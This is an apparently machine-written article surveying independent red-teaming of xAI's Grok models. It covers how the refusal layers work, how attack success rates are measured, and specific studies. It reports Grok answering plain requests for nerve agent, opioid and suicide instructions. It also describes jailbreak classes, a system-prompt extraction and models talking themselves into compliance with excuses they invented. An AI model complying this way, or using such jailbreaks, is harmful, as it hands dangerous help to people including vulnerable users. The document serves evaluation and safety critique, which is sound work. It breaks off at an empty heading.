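# Independent Red-Teaming of the Safeguards on Grok Models

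## Grok models, their safeguards and how outsiders test them

xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, develops Grok, a family of large language models: AI systems that take in text and reply in text. The public uses Grok through a website, phone apps and the social network X. Developers use it through an API, the interface through which their programs call a model directly, outside the company's own app. Like its competitors, xAI intends its models to decline some requests, chiefly those for help with weapons of mass destruction, violent crime, child sexual abuse or suicide.

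Since 2024, researchers outside the company have red-teamed Grok's safeguards, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Several reported that they needed little effort to obtain dangerous instructions. Testing in July 2025 found that Grok 4 refused almost nothing when called through the API without any standing instructions. Each finding applies only to the model, product, instructions and date tested, and xAI has often changed its models, products and instructions.

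### Releases and names

The company's name has changed too. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. In July the AI business took the name SpaceXAI, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) recounts. The legal entity is still XAI LLC, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) treats the two names as interchangeable. (A model card is a developer's published document on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards.) On October 4, 2026 Musk announced yet another name, SpaceXSI, after President Trump had pushed for the term "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The models have remained Grok throughout:

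- Grok 3: February 19, 2025, the date of the beta version in xAI's list of announcements.
- Grok 4: July 9, 2025. It has a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem in text before it answers. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20, six weeks after the launch.
- Grok 4 Fast: September 19, 2025, the date of xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). This cheaper and quicker model can skip the reasoning.
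- Grok 4.1: November 17, 2025, the date of xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).
- Grok 4.20: April 7, 2026, the date of xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Despite its number it is older than Grok 4.3, which reached Google's cloud platform on May 27.
- Grok 4.5: July 8, 2026. xAI pitched it more as a tool for coding and office work than as a chatbot, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted.
- Grok 4.6: August 12, 2026.
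- Grok 4.7: September 21, 2026, the current flagship. It has a larger base model and, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), an entirely new set of safeguards.

A model's release date does not show which model a tester used. xAI first offered Grok 4.6 through the API, its coding tools and add-ins for office software, and planned to bring it to the website, the phone apps and X later. Anyone who tried "Grok" in the phone app on launch day was therefore using an older model. Findings on Grok 4 from the summer of 2025 also need a new test before they can be applied to Grok 4.7.

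### What "unfiltered" covers

xAI has marketed Grok as "unfiltered", a chatbot that will take up subjects its rivals avoid. Musk made a related pitch for Grok 4.5, which he called "maximally truth-seeking" next to its competitors. The attitude also found its way into the instructions that xAI gave the model. The day before Grok 4 came out, Grok 3 made antisemitic remarks on X, as CBS News reported. xAI removed posts and announced, in a statement that TechCentral quoted, that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, recorded xAI's later explanation. The company blamed a set of prompts, one of which told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". xAI had not included them among the prompts it publishes.

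Offensive output of this kind differs from dangerous help. A company may decide to allow insults, crude jokes or sexual writing about adults, and a tester who counts these as failures is mostly recording a disagreement with that decision. But xAI has undertaken to withhold instructions for a weapon. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes a basic refusal policy under which its public models should decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm to others. Suicide does not fit that wording, since the harm is not to others, but the Grok 4 card separately lists self-harm among the things the safeguards should stop, along with sexual material involving children. Sexual content may therefore be something the company has chosen to allow or a safeguard failure, depending on whether it involves adults or children.

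Grok's racist output and any weakness in its safeguards against helping with weapons may still have a common cause. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that nobody could push other companies' models into racism by adjusting a system prompt, and that Grok's lapse therefore pointed to a looser approach to safety at xAI. The argument is plausible, because a model that follows almost any instruction about tone may also follow almost any instruction about weapons. But it infers one kind of output from another, and it is not difficult to test directly how Grok responds to requests about weapons.

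### Three sources of a refusal

A refusal, in which a model declines a request, can come from the model's training, its system prompt or an input filter.

Before deploying Grok 4.20, xAI fine-tuned the model on worked examples that reason about the refusal policy. It then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the responses a developer wants, to both harmful and harmless requests. The harmless requests matter because a model trained only on harmful ones could end up refusing anything that sounds alarming. xAI also used the model to generate attacks for this training. The model is meant to refuse when a request shows clear intent to cause harm. xAI acknowledges in the Grok 4 model card that a model has little context and often cannot tell malice from curiosity. Some neutrally worded questions about dangerous subjects will therefore get an answer by design.

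The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. xAI writes it for the consumer products, while developers using the API can write their own or send none. In the same card, xAI reports that putting the refusal policy in Grok 4's system prompt greatly reduced the rate at which the model answered harmful requests, and that a warning about jailbreaks also helped. (A jailbreak is wording or conversation designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.) xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which covers a coding model from August 2025, describes training the model to rank the safety policy above the rest of the system prompt, and the system prompt above the user's messages. xAI supplies that policy in a safety prefix, a fixed text placed before any system prompt a developer writes.

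An input filter is a separate classifier that blocks certain requests before the model answers them. An argument that persuades the model to comply may not get past the filter, which is the reason for having both. The filters on Grok models cover a narrow range of requests. By August 20, 2025, xAI ran them on Grok 4 in both the API and the consumer products, for categories including biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. It judged the refusal policy sufficient for hacking. A year later, in the card for Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI described filters on only "some deployment surfaces".

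To see how the layers combine, suppose a company does not want its chatbot to reveal the endings of detective novels. It trains the model on examples of polite refusal, writes "do not reveal endings" into the app's system prompt, and runs a filter to catch questions about the murderer's identity. When a reader asks such a question in the app, the filter checks it first. If the filter misses an unusual phrasing, the system prompt instruction still applies, and if a clever framing overcomes the instruction, the model's training may still produce a refusal. If a developer sends the same question through the API with no system prompt, the instruction is absent. If the company runs its filter only in the app, the filter is absent too, and the outcome depends on training alone. The company may never have tested whether training is enough by itself, because it always ran its tests with the instruction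 in place.

Grok 4 is also available through other companies' platforms. Microsoft resells access to it, and customers there are partly responsible for the outer layers of safeguards. In its catalogue entry, *Grok 4*, Microsoft tells them to add their own safety messages, use its content filter, and run their own evaluations before deploying the model.

An answer from the bare API reflects the model's training and whatever xAI had added to the API on the test date. It is weak evidence of what a teenager would see in the phone app. A refusal in the app usually does not show which layer produced it or whether the other layers would also have refused.

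### How a red-team test works

A test needs a set of requests, a judge to read the replies, and a rule for what counts as harmful. The tester may send the requests plainly or wrap them in a jailbreak. The attack may use one message (single-turn) or adapt over several (multi-turn). Some tests instead use prompt injection, in which the tester tries to override the user's or operator's instructions by planting others in material the model reads.

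xAI's own test of Grok 4 shows the ordinary construction. The company wrote harmful queries with clear criminal intent and translated them into several languages, which gave it thousands of items. It sent them plainly, then with a jailbreak in the user's message, then with a jailbreak in the system prompt. A second model graded each reply. For the consumer version xAI left out the last of these conditions, because users there cannot supply a system prompt.

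Human judges can recognise a reply that sounds willing but contains nothing usable, but they are slow and often disagree. A model can grade thousands of replies in an afternoon, but its errors distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of requests, and the model grading it catches every failure but also mistakes 3% of proper refusals for failures. The measured failure rate would be about 4%, and most of the replies counted as failures would be proper refusals.

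A test's result depends on how replies are scored. In the Grok 4 card, xAI counted queries that the model answered when it should have refused. For Grok 4.6, it counted attacks in which the model provided disallowed assistance, which appears to let an evasive or empty answer pass. In its stricter self-harm test for Grok 4.6, a refusal also fails if it does not direct the user to help, so the same reply can pass one test and fail another. If a test contains only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. xAI's hacking test for Grok 4.6 addresses this by including benign tasks that the model should complete.

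Most testers summarise their results as an attack success rate, the number of attempts that obtained the forbidden output divided by the number of attempts. Resistance is the remainder: 30 successes in 100 attempts make a success rate of 30% and a resistance of 70%. The requests are a sample of those the tester might have sent, and a model's reply can vary from one try to the next, so the rate has a margin of error. For a rate p from n attempts, the approximate 95% half-width is

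1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n).

At a failure rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way for 20 attempts, 10 points for 100 and 3 points for 1,000. Comparing two models takes more data than estimating the rate for one. If one model fails on 50 of 100 requests and another on 60 of a separate 100, the margin of error for the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or about 14 points, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance.

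The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. Ten refusals in ten attempts give a half-width of zero, yet a model with a true failure rate of 26% would produce that result about one time in twenty. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they seldom are. If a tester translates 500 queries into six languages and the model responds the same way to every version of a query, the 3,000 attempts provide only as much information as 500, and the real margin is about two and a half times the calculated one. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries. A tester who counts the requests that succeeded at least once will therefore report a much higher attack success rate than one who counts individual attempts, even with the same model and prompts.

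### Who tests Grok, and what they sell

Security companies have published many of the outside tests of Grok. Some sell red-teaming as a service or as software, and others sell protection, such as filters that a customer can place in front of a model. The research team of a large networking company that also sells security products has published results, as has an anonymous researcher. xAI invites other evaluators. For Grok 4.6, it gave third parties an unrestricted configuration to measure the model's hacking ability, and it used results from Scale AI for refusals on radiological and nuclear topics. Invited evaluators can get access that no customer has, but xAI decides what to put in its model card.

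A company that sells safeguards for AI models can use a high failure rate as advertising, and it can get one without inventing anything. It can choose requests it already knows the model handles badly, test the bare API and describe the result as "Grok", use a loose definition of harm, or publish only the tests with alarming results. The margin of error does not reflect these choices because it measures only chance variation. Percentages from such a company therefore deserve less trust than its description of what it did, and they deserve very little if it gives no description.

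Figures from companies that sell security products can still be informative. A single authentic transcript of a model giving detailed help with a weapon shows that the failure is possible, whatever the tester hoped to sell. If the tester has disclosed the method, anyone with an API account can repeat the test while the model remains available, and a security company would damage its reputation if nobody could reproduce its results. Biased scoring also distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts absolute rates. A harsh judge or a loose rule applied to every model alike raises all the scores but may leave the ranking intact, unless the tester tuned the attacks to one model. xAI also has a commercial interest, since it sells the models whose refusal rates it publishes.

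An anonymous researcher has no obvious sales motive, but readers also have no named person to hold to account. The findings have to rest on the record of the prompts the researcher sent, the settings used, and the model's responses.

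## Plain requests for dangerous instructions to Grok 4

An anonymous researcher who posts on X as Eleventh Hour tested Grok 4 on July 10 and 11, 2025, just after its launch. The results appeared on the forum LessWrong as *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). Eleventh Hour objected that Grok gave instructions for weapons, drugs and suicide to a user who did little more than ask, but did not mind a chatbot writing pornography or voicing politically incorrect opinions.

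### The requests and the answers

Eleventh Hour avoided role-play, social engineering and gradual escalation. At most, Eleventh Hour told Grok to ignore extraneous instructions and added a weak claim of educational purpose. The post covers seven requests, two of them about nerve agents.

| Request | Sign that the model recognised a danger | The answer, by Eleventh Hour's account |
|---|---|---|
| First nerve agent | Reasoning summary called manufacture dangerous and illegal | Several pages of detailed instructions |
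| Second nerve agent | Answer mentioned extreme toxicity | Comprehensive instructions |
| Synthetic opioid | Reasoning summary noted that production without a licence is illegal | Full instructions, with a remark that the ingredients are legally out of reach |
| Extremist propaganda | None reported | Long Arabic text calling for mass violence |
| Nuclear weapon | Grok called such a guide dangerous and legally restricted | High-level outline |
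| Plague bacteria | None; the reasoning had nothing to do with the task | Willing to assist |
| Suicide | Answer stressed that the act was final | Step-by-step instructions |

Some of these requests were less plain than the rest. One identified a nerve agent by a military code. The opioid request referred to a drug mentioned earlier in the conversation in connection with tariffs, and the suicide request hinted at its subject without naming it. This wording barely hid the subjects, and Grok recognized all of them, so it hardly excuses the answers. But in a strict test of plain requests, each request would have named its subject outright and started a new conversation.

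Eleventh Hour did not test malicious code, child safety or advanced biological weapons, but predicted that nothing would reasonably stop Grok from helping with such weapons. The plague request is weak evidence for this prediction because Grok was willing to help but could not find enough information to do so, according to *Grok 4 passes Claude, DeepSeek in LLM rankings despite safety concerns* (2025), Creative Collaboration's reprint of a Mashable article.

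### App or API

Eleventh Hour does not name the product, but the evidence strongly suggests it was the consumer app. The post describes Grok as available to anyone with $30, and Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gave $30 a month as the price of regular Grok 4, whereas developers using the API pay by the amount of text. The post also quotes summaries of the model's reasoning. xAI hid the full reasoning, as Willison noted at the launch, but the app displayed a summary. On July 11, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced one of these summaries from a subscriber's account. It has the same short bullet points as those in the post and also shows the model searching X.

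The answers therefore came from Grok 4 with xAI's own system prompt in place, and any subscriber could have received them. Willison got the model to repeat its system prompt on July 11. The lines he picked out concern the choice of sources and politically incorrect claims. It is unclear whether the prompt also contained a refusal policy on those two days. xAI added filters a few days after the tests.

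### Recognition and willingness

For the first nerve agent, the reasoning summary showed that Grok worked out what the code meant, described manufacture as dangerous and illegal, and considered giving only historical or general information. It then researched the subject and supplied the detailed steps anyway. Eleventh Hour concluded from such cases that the model could recognise harmful requests and was simply unwilling to refuse them.

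The remedy depends on why the model answers. A firm rule may be enough if it can tell a nerve agent from a pesticide and answers anyway, but a model that cannot tell them apart needs more knowledge, or a filter that can.

Of the seven cases, only the first nerve agent, the opioid and the nuclear weapon directly support the conclusion. In the plague case, the displayed reasoning digressed into a search for xAI's announcements, which is not evidence of recognition. The summaries were also made for display and may leave out the step that led to the answer.

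xAI's own account fits Eleventh Hour's diagnosis fairly well. In the Grok 4 card of August 20, 2025, xAI attributed to earlier generations of Grok "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". The improvement that followed when xAI put the refusal policy in Grok 4's system prompt points the same way. A few paragraphs of policy cannot teach a model chemistry, so most of the knowledge must already have been there. The policy does list kinds of crime to refuse, however, and the list may have helped the model to classify some requests.

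In its *Risk Management Framework* of the same date, xAI (2025) said that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without safety-specific training data. This claim is hard to reconcile with the answers from July, unless the model did not classify the requests as malicious. That is a real possibility, which Eleventh Hour does not consider. A model can classify a subject as dangerous and still treat a malicious request about it as harmless, particularly when the person asking claims an educational purpose.

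Research on other models suggests how this could happen. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models that had been given extra reasoning training on harmless mathematical or programming problems. They sent each model 313 plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak. Attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the versions with reasoning training. Yet when asked to label the requests as safe or unsafe, the reasoning models were correct 95% to 99% of the time.

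In 20% to 60% of the successful cases, the model's written reasoning contained an excuse that the user had not given, such as that someone asking about card theft was a security professional or that a question about extremism was for a story. In more than 85% of the cases with such an excuse, the reasoning had also identified the request as harmful. Eleventh Hour's educational caveat provided Grok with this kind of excuse in the prompt.

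Yong and Bach also found a direction in one model's internal activity that tracked how harmful a request seemed, and another that tracked compliance. In one worked example, the harmfulness signal weakened and the compliance signal grew as the excuses accumulated. When they strengthened the harmfulness signal after an excuse, the model started refusing again. A model that begins by calling a request illegal may therefore no longer treat it as harmful by the time it answers. If Grok 4 worked the same way, its willingness to comply and its failure to recognize harm would not be separate faults.

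Yong and Bach did not test Grok. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and they used a low threshold for counting an answer as harmful, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The safest reading of the July tests is that Grok 4 could identify several dangerous subjects but did not reliably refuse requests about them. Fixing this might not have been hard, since Yong and Bach raised one small model's refusal rate above 95% by adding as few as 50 safety examples to its training.

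### How much seven answers can establish

The post does not give the number of attempts, so its seven published answers cannot be used to calculate an attack success rate. xAI's August framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry before release, and the post does not show whether Grok 4 would have met that condition in July. Eleventh Hour chose the examples, and at least one was worded through trial and error. In the comments, the author explained that a further self-harm example, posted on X, was optimised to be short and to work in the first message.

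Eleventh Hour did not test the same requests on any rival model. The closest thing to a comparison happened by accident, when LessWrong's moderators sent the post to OpenAI's API for a routine spam check and the API rejected it as a possible breach of usage policy. But the API's filter was reacting to a page full of weapons material, which is quite different from a model declining a single question.

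No chemist or biologist checked the instructions, and a language model can easily write long, confident, detailed instructions that would not work. Eleventh Hour conceded that the nuclear answer was "obviously not very actionable", since an ordinary person cannot get the material, and called it probably the least severe item. xAI takes the same view of nuclear weapons in its August framework, which relies on strict controls over the materials.

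The post shows that in the two days after the launch, an ordinary subscriber could get Grok 4 to attempt detailed answers on subjects that almost any refusal policy would cover. The post's title goes further than this evidence, because Eleventh Hour left several kinds of request untested and did not report any that Grok refused.

### Earlier reports on Grok 3

Eleventh Hour said that Grok 3 had also given nerve agent instructions "under some conditions" and would write extremist propaganda under most. Other users had complained about that model within days of its release in February 2025. Linus Ekenstam, the cofounder of a software company, wrote on X that Grok 3 had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for chemical weapons and a list of suppliers. He had also obtained plans to assassinate Musk and other prominent people. The Daily Dot's *‘Turn it off’* collected his posts and several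 others. Another user shared a conversation about making illegal drugs and escaping detection, and reported that Grok had then devised a chemical weapon of its own. Others got information on 3D-printed firearms.

These reports are weaker evidence than the LessWrong post because they are social media posts with little detail about how the users phrased their requests, and at least one user described her method as an easy jailbreak. Grok 3 ran both inside X and on a separate website, and it is unclear from the reports which version each person used. The Daily Dot also mentions complaints from January 2025 that Grok had explained how to make explosives and linked to shops that sold the supplies. Grok 3 had not yet come out, so those complaints must be about an older model.

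Ekenstam and about nine others tried to reach xAI, and he asked the company to switch the model off temporarily. xAI responded by adding safeguards. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes him as saying that the triggers seemed to be working, although it was "still possible to work around some of it". This account of the fix is Ekenstam's and includes no measurements from before or after it.

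xAI had a policy on paper by then. On February 20, 2025, the day after the date of the Grok 3 beta, xAI (2025) issued a draft risk management framework. It promised heightened safeguards against requests for step-by-step instructions for mass violence, and listed refusal training and filters among the possible means. But the draft was to apply only to future models not yet in development, which left out Grok 3. xAI planned an updated version within three months. The framework of August 20 arrived after six, with Grok 4 already on sale.

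### Whether the missing refusals matter

Commenters on the LessWrong post argued about whether Grok's failures mattered. One asked readers not to confuse existential risk, the danger that AI might disempower or kill everyone, with brand safety, a company's concern to keep ugly output away from its name. This commenter argued that a system's danger depends chiefly on its capability. In this view, any model can be made to produce hideous text before its developer trains it to behave, and that training does not remove the underlying abilities and would not restrain a future system capable of acting against people. The commenter was sorry to see Musk building frontier models at all, and thought people should judge that instead.

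The same commenter granted that refusals might affect existential risk, but was unsure in which direction. Researchers hope to use some AI models to supervise others. A model that never refuses an instruction might supervise better, while one trained never to produce anything bad might make fewer mistakes. The commenter thought either effect would be small compared with that of making models larger. When another participant called the nerve agent answers a sign of negligence, the commenter replied, "Ignoring safety theater is not negligence."

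Even a critic of xAI can accept part of this. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a hostile review of the August framework, calls the company's strategy against misuse disappointing but much less important than its failings elsewhere, because the strategy mostly affects a fraction of misuse risks.

The best reply in the thread drew on xAI's own documents. After the Grok 4 card appeared, a commenter pointed out that xAI claimed safeguards stopped the model from helping with biological or chemical weapons, not that the model was too weak to help. With the safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 47% on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, where human experts average 38%. On practical questions in virology, it scored 60% through the API and 71% in the web version, against 22% for experts. xAI cautions that such scores measure knowledge and do not necessarily mean greater risk, but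 it rated the overall risk low "with these mitigations" in place. In its August framework, xAI calls the refusal policy its most basic safeguard against malicious use. xAI (2025) still warned in its December framework that advanced models without safeguards could make biological or chemical weapons easier to develop.

This reply does not depend on whether refusals reduce existential risk. A company that relies on a safeguard and then releases a model without a working version of it has failed by its own standard. If xAI had called refusals safety theatre, that would be a good defence, but xAI has said the opposite.

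Specialists disagree about how much the instructions would help an attacker. Around January 2026, Henrys reported in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*, an investigation for the British radio station LBC, that Grok at first steered away from detailed questions about chemical and biological weapons, but that getting past this took less than five minutes. Rival chatbots' safeguards held. The article does not specify the Grok version, and the result is not evidence about plain requests because Henrys had to work around refusals.

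LBC asked experts about the material, which Eleventh Hour did not. James Milnes, a former weapons specialist at the British defence ministry and NATO, said that most of the knowledge had been available for years and that intent, materials and practical skill were still the real constraints. Lennie Phillips, who investigated chemical attacks in Syria, thought the answers widened the pool of potential users and made those users harder to catch, because the answers included advice on what gives people away. Both may be right, since Milnes is describing what stops a typical person, while Phillips is concerned with the few who already have the intent and would benefit from advice on avoiding mistakes.

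Suicide instructions raise a more immediate concern because the person asking may not need rare materials or skill to follow them. Eleventh Hour largely accepted the argument about existential risk and considered self-harm the most serious finding. The opposing commenter preferred a model that answers straightforwardly to one that applies its own sense of what is proper, and did not think the instructions under discussion would seriously harm anyone. Eleventh Hour replied that a model that resists at least adds some friction, and that vulnerable people could otherwise get such material very easily.

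Other chatbots share this weakness. Northeastern Global News (2025) described an experiment in which researchers got self-harm information from several chatbots, and only Pi AI refused throughout. The researchers accepted that the information exists elsewhere, but objected that a chatbot delivers it quickly and in detail, without the precautions that doctors, journalists and Google take. OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026) records the death of a 16-year-old in England who had got past ChatGPT's safeguards by claiming that his questions were for research. Eleventh Hour tried much the same excuse on Grok.

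The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, states that the chatbot's failure directly contributed to the death. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* objects to claims of this kind because very little is known about what drives a person to suicide. That is a good reason not to blame one death on one cause. It is a weaker reason for supplying the instructions, since a chatbot can refuse and direct the user to help with almost no harm to anyone. In *Grok gives out detailed information on suicide methods and techniques*, Henrys put the same reworded requests to three chatbots, apparently in autumn 2025. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot refused and directed the user to help. Grok also listed sources of support, but only after the information on methods. Its displayed reasoning had included the points that the details might assist self-harm and that suicide was not on its list of disallowed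 activities.

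## Tests with known jailbreak prompts on Grok 3 and Grok 4

Jailbreaks that work on one chatbot soon circulate, and security companies collect them. Trying a collection on a new model takes little time, so results often appear within days of a release. Adversa AI, which sells automated red-teaming, and Holistic AI, which sells software for auditing AI models, both tested Grok 3 this way in February 2025. Adversa AI had tested an older Grok the year before, and Holistic AI later tested Grok 4.

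### Adversa AI's comparison of 2024

Adversa AI's *LLM Red Teaming*, published on April 2, 2024, compared Grok with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's LLaMA, Mistral's Le Chat and Microsoft's Bing. Adversa AI does not give the version of Grok, but Grok 3 was not released until ten months later. The company describes testing chatbots, so xAI's system prompt was presumably in place.

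Adversa AI sorts jailbreaks into three classes. Linguistic jailbreaks rely on wording and psychology, programming jailbreaks exploit the model's ability to follow code, and adversarial jailbreaks use text that looks different from a forbidden request but that the model processes in much the same way. The company tried one known example of each class, plus an attack that mixed methods, on every chatbot.

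Three of the four attacks worked on Grok and Le Chat, two on ChatGPT, one each on Claude and Bing, and none on LLaMA. Gemini scored one and a half because one of its answers was vague. The adversarial attack failed on all of them.

Grok tied for last place, but Adversa AI's cofounder Alex Polyakov called it the worst because it answered questions about explosives, car theft and an illegal drug without any jailbreak, as he explained in The Register's *X's Grok AI is great* (2024). Since those subjects required no jailbreak, the testers moved to a request concerning the sexual abuse of a child. Grok refused it at first, then complied under at least two of the four jailbreak methods. According to Polyakov, no other chatbot gave a reasonable reply to this request under any jailbreak.

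The tie thus makes Grok look better than it should, because Grok failed on a worse request than Le Chat but received the same score. But the ranking as a whole is unreliable. With four attempts per chatbot, a gap between three successes and one could easily be chance. The testers also treated the chatbots differently, for example by asking Grok several follow-up questions in the programming test. The plain answers are more informative than the ranking, and they resemble what users later reported of Grok 3 and Grok 4.

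Polyakov accepted that xAI might choose to answer questions about explosives or drugs, because unfiltered replies set its product apart, but he thought the company should do much better at refusing whatever it had decided to refuse. By that standard, only the request about a child exposed a failed safeguard. The Register asked X whether it planned to add protections and got no reply.

### Grok 3 and its leaked system prompt

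Adversa AI's *Grok 3 Jailbreak and AI Red Teaming* is dated February 18, 2025, a day before the beta's date in xAI's list of announcements, but people could evidently use the model already. ZDNET's *Yikes* (2025) identifies the model as the Grok 3 Reasoning beta. xAI did not yet offer Grok 3 through an API, so the testers must have used a consumer product, with xAI's system prompt in place.

Adversa AI began with a known linguistic jailbreak, planning to invent a new one if it failed. It worked, and Grok 3 answered requests about explosives, an illegal drug and the disposal of a body. Adversa AI reported that a programming jailbreak and an adversarial jailbreak also worked, and found the answers more detailed than those of any earlier reasoning model. Polyakov told ZDNET that a jailbroken model with strong safeguards often gives only a vague outline, whereas Grok gave instructions that a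 person could carry out. Adversa AI does not mention any expert who checked whether the instructions would work.

Sources agree that three jailbreak techniques worked in Adversa AI's tests of Grok 3, but they differ on whether a fourth failed. Adversa AI wrote that "every jailbreak approach and every risk was successful", and its page covers three attacks, one from each class, all of which succeeded. ZDNET also counted three methods. Tangermann's *Researchers Find Elon Musk’s New Grok AI Is Extremely Vulnerable to Hacking*, published by the news site Futurism, reported that three of four techniques had worked. The fourth probably comes from *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025), a comparison Adversa AI had published two weeks earlier, which included a mixed attack. Three out of three is therefore the better-supported count, though Tangermann could still be right if the company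 also tried the mixed attack on Grok 3, failed, and left the failure off its page.

The rival scores also come from the earlier comparison. On February 4, 2025, Adversa AI reported that OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had withstood all four attacks. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max failed against three, and DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi 1.5 and an experimental Gemini model failed against all four. Polyakov concluded that Grok 3's safety was "on par with Chinese LLMs, not Western-grade security". His own table contradicts that contrast, because Gemini is a Western model and did as badly as any. Adversa AI excused Gemini as a model still in development, but Grok 3 was also unfinished, as a beta. The comparison is also careless with its counts, listing two models that fell to the programming attack in its text and four in its table.

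Adversa AI also extracted Grok 3's system prompt. Grok declined a direct request for it but produced the full text when the testers used what they called "advanced tricks". Polyakov considered this more serious than a jailbreak because attackers can use the prompt to plan further attacks. That is true to the extent that the safeguards are instructions in the prompt, since an attacker who can read a rule can word requests to get around it. But a system prompt contains no dangerous knowledge, and xAI has since started publishing prompts itself. A model can also invent a plausible prompt when pressed for one, and Adversa AI doesn't describe checking that the text was genuine. The leak mainly shows that Grok 3 could be induced to provide something it had just refused, which the jailbreaks had already shown.

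Polyakov worried more about prompt injection against agents, programs in which a model acts on a user's behalf. For example, an incoming message could cause a model that answers email to send out malicious links. Adversa AI did not test this on Grok 3.

### Holistic AI's 37 prompts

Adversa AI tried a handful of attacks, too few to estimate a success rate. Holistic AI's *Grok-3 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* used 37 prompts drawn from the company's own datasets and published security research. Several were famous prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules. The company's *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library* dates the audit to February 25, 2025.

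No API was available, so the testers entered the prompts in the app, where xAI's system prompt was in place. They used "Think", the app's reasoning mode, so that they could compare Grok 3 with other reasoning models. A language model classified the replies as safe or unsafe, and people then checked the classifications. Grok 3 blocked one of the 37 prompts.

Holistic AI gave other models the same audit within a few weeks. The intervals in the last column are worked out below.

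| Model | Audit published | Prompts blocked | 95% interval for resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 28, 2025 | 37 of 37 | 91% to 100% |
| OpenAI o1 | By February 25, 2025 | 37 of 37 | 91% to 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | March 14, 2025 | 36 of 37 | 86% to 99.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | February 5, 2025 | 12 of 37 | 20% to 49% |
| Grok 3 | February 25, 2025 | 1 of 37 | 0.5% to 14% |

For Grok 3, the simple margin-of-error formula gives an impossible range, from about −2.5% to 8%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. Roughly speaking, it contains every true rate at which the observed count would not be surprising. Its limits are

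(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Grok 3, p is 1/37, or 0.027. The formula puts the middle of the interval at 7.2% and its half-width at 6.7 points, so the interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. For DeepSeek R1, p is 12/37, or 0.324. The middle is 34.1% and the half-width 14.5 points, which gives about 20% to 49%.

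The two intervals do not overlap, so even this small test shows a difference between Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1 on prompts of this kind. Comparing the models prompt by prompt supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek R1 must have blocked at least 11 prompts that worked on Grok 3, and Grok 3 can have blocked at most one that worked on DeepSeek R1. If the models were equally resistant, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 1 would occur about three times in a thousand. GPT-4.5 scored only one prompt below the two models with perfect scores, which is too small a gap for this test to distinguish them.

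However, the 37 prompts are probably not independent, since many famous jailbreaks are variations on one idea. If they carried only as much information as 12 unrelated prompts, the intervals for Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1 would widen to roughly 0% to 28% and 13% to 60%, and would overlap. Grok 3's interval would still not overlap with those of the models at the top.

It is less clear what counted as a failure. *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (Lazzaro, 2025), an article for Fortune, described the 37 prompts as a test of whether a model would show unintended behaviour or bypass its constraints. A model might fail such a test by taking on the rule-free character and swearing at the user. xAI sold Grok as unfiltered, and some of Grok's 36 failures may have been of this sort. Holistic AI does not break the failures down by subject, so the audit does not show how often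 a jailbreak led to help with weapons or other serious crime.

The settings may also have differed between models. Lazzaro reports that Holistic AI gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a fixed limit on the length of its reasoning, which suggests that the testers used it through an API, without the Anthropic app's system prompt. Grok 3 had its app's system prompt and did far worse, so this difference is unlikely to explain the gap.

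Holistic AI also gave the other models in the table 200 more prompts, on sensitive topics and known weak points. It told Lazzaro that it could not run so many on Grok 3 without an API. The other models' results suggest that resistance to jailbreaks may have little to do with how safely a model handles other requests. DeepSeek R1 gave 27 unsafe replies to 237 prompts. If the 237 include the 37 jailbreaks, as the arithmetic suggests, 25 of the 27 came from jailbreaks and only 2 from the other 200 prompts. OpenAI's o1 gave 5 unsafe replies, all to the other 200. R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1 but may have been slightly safer on the other prompts.

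### Grok 4 through the API

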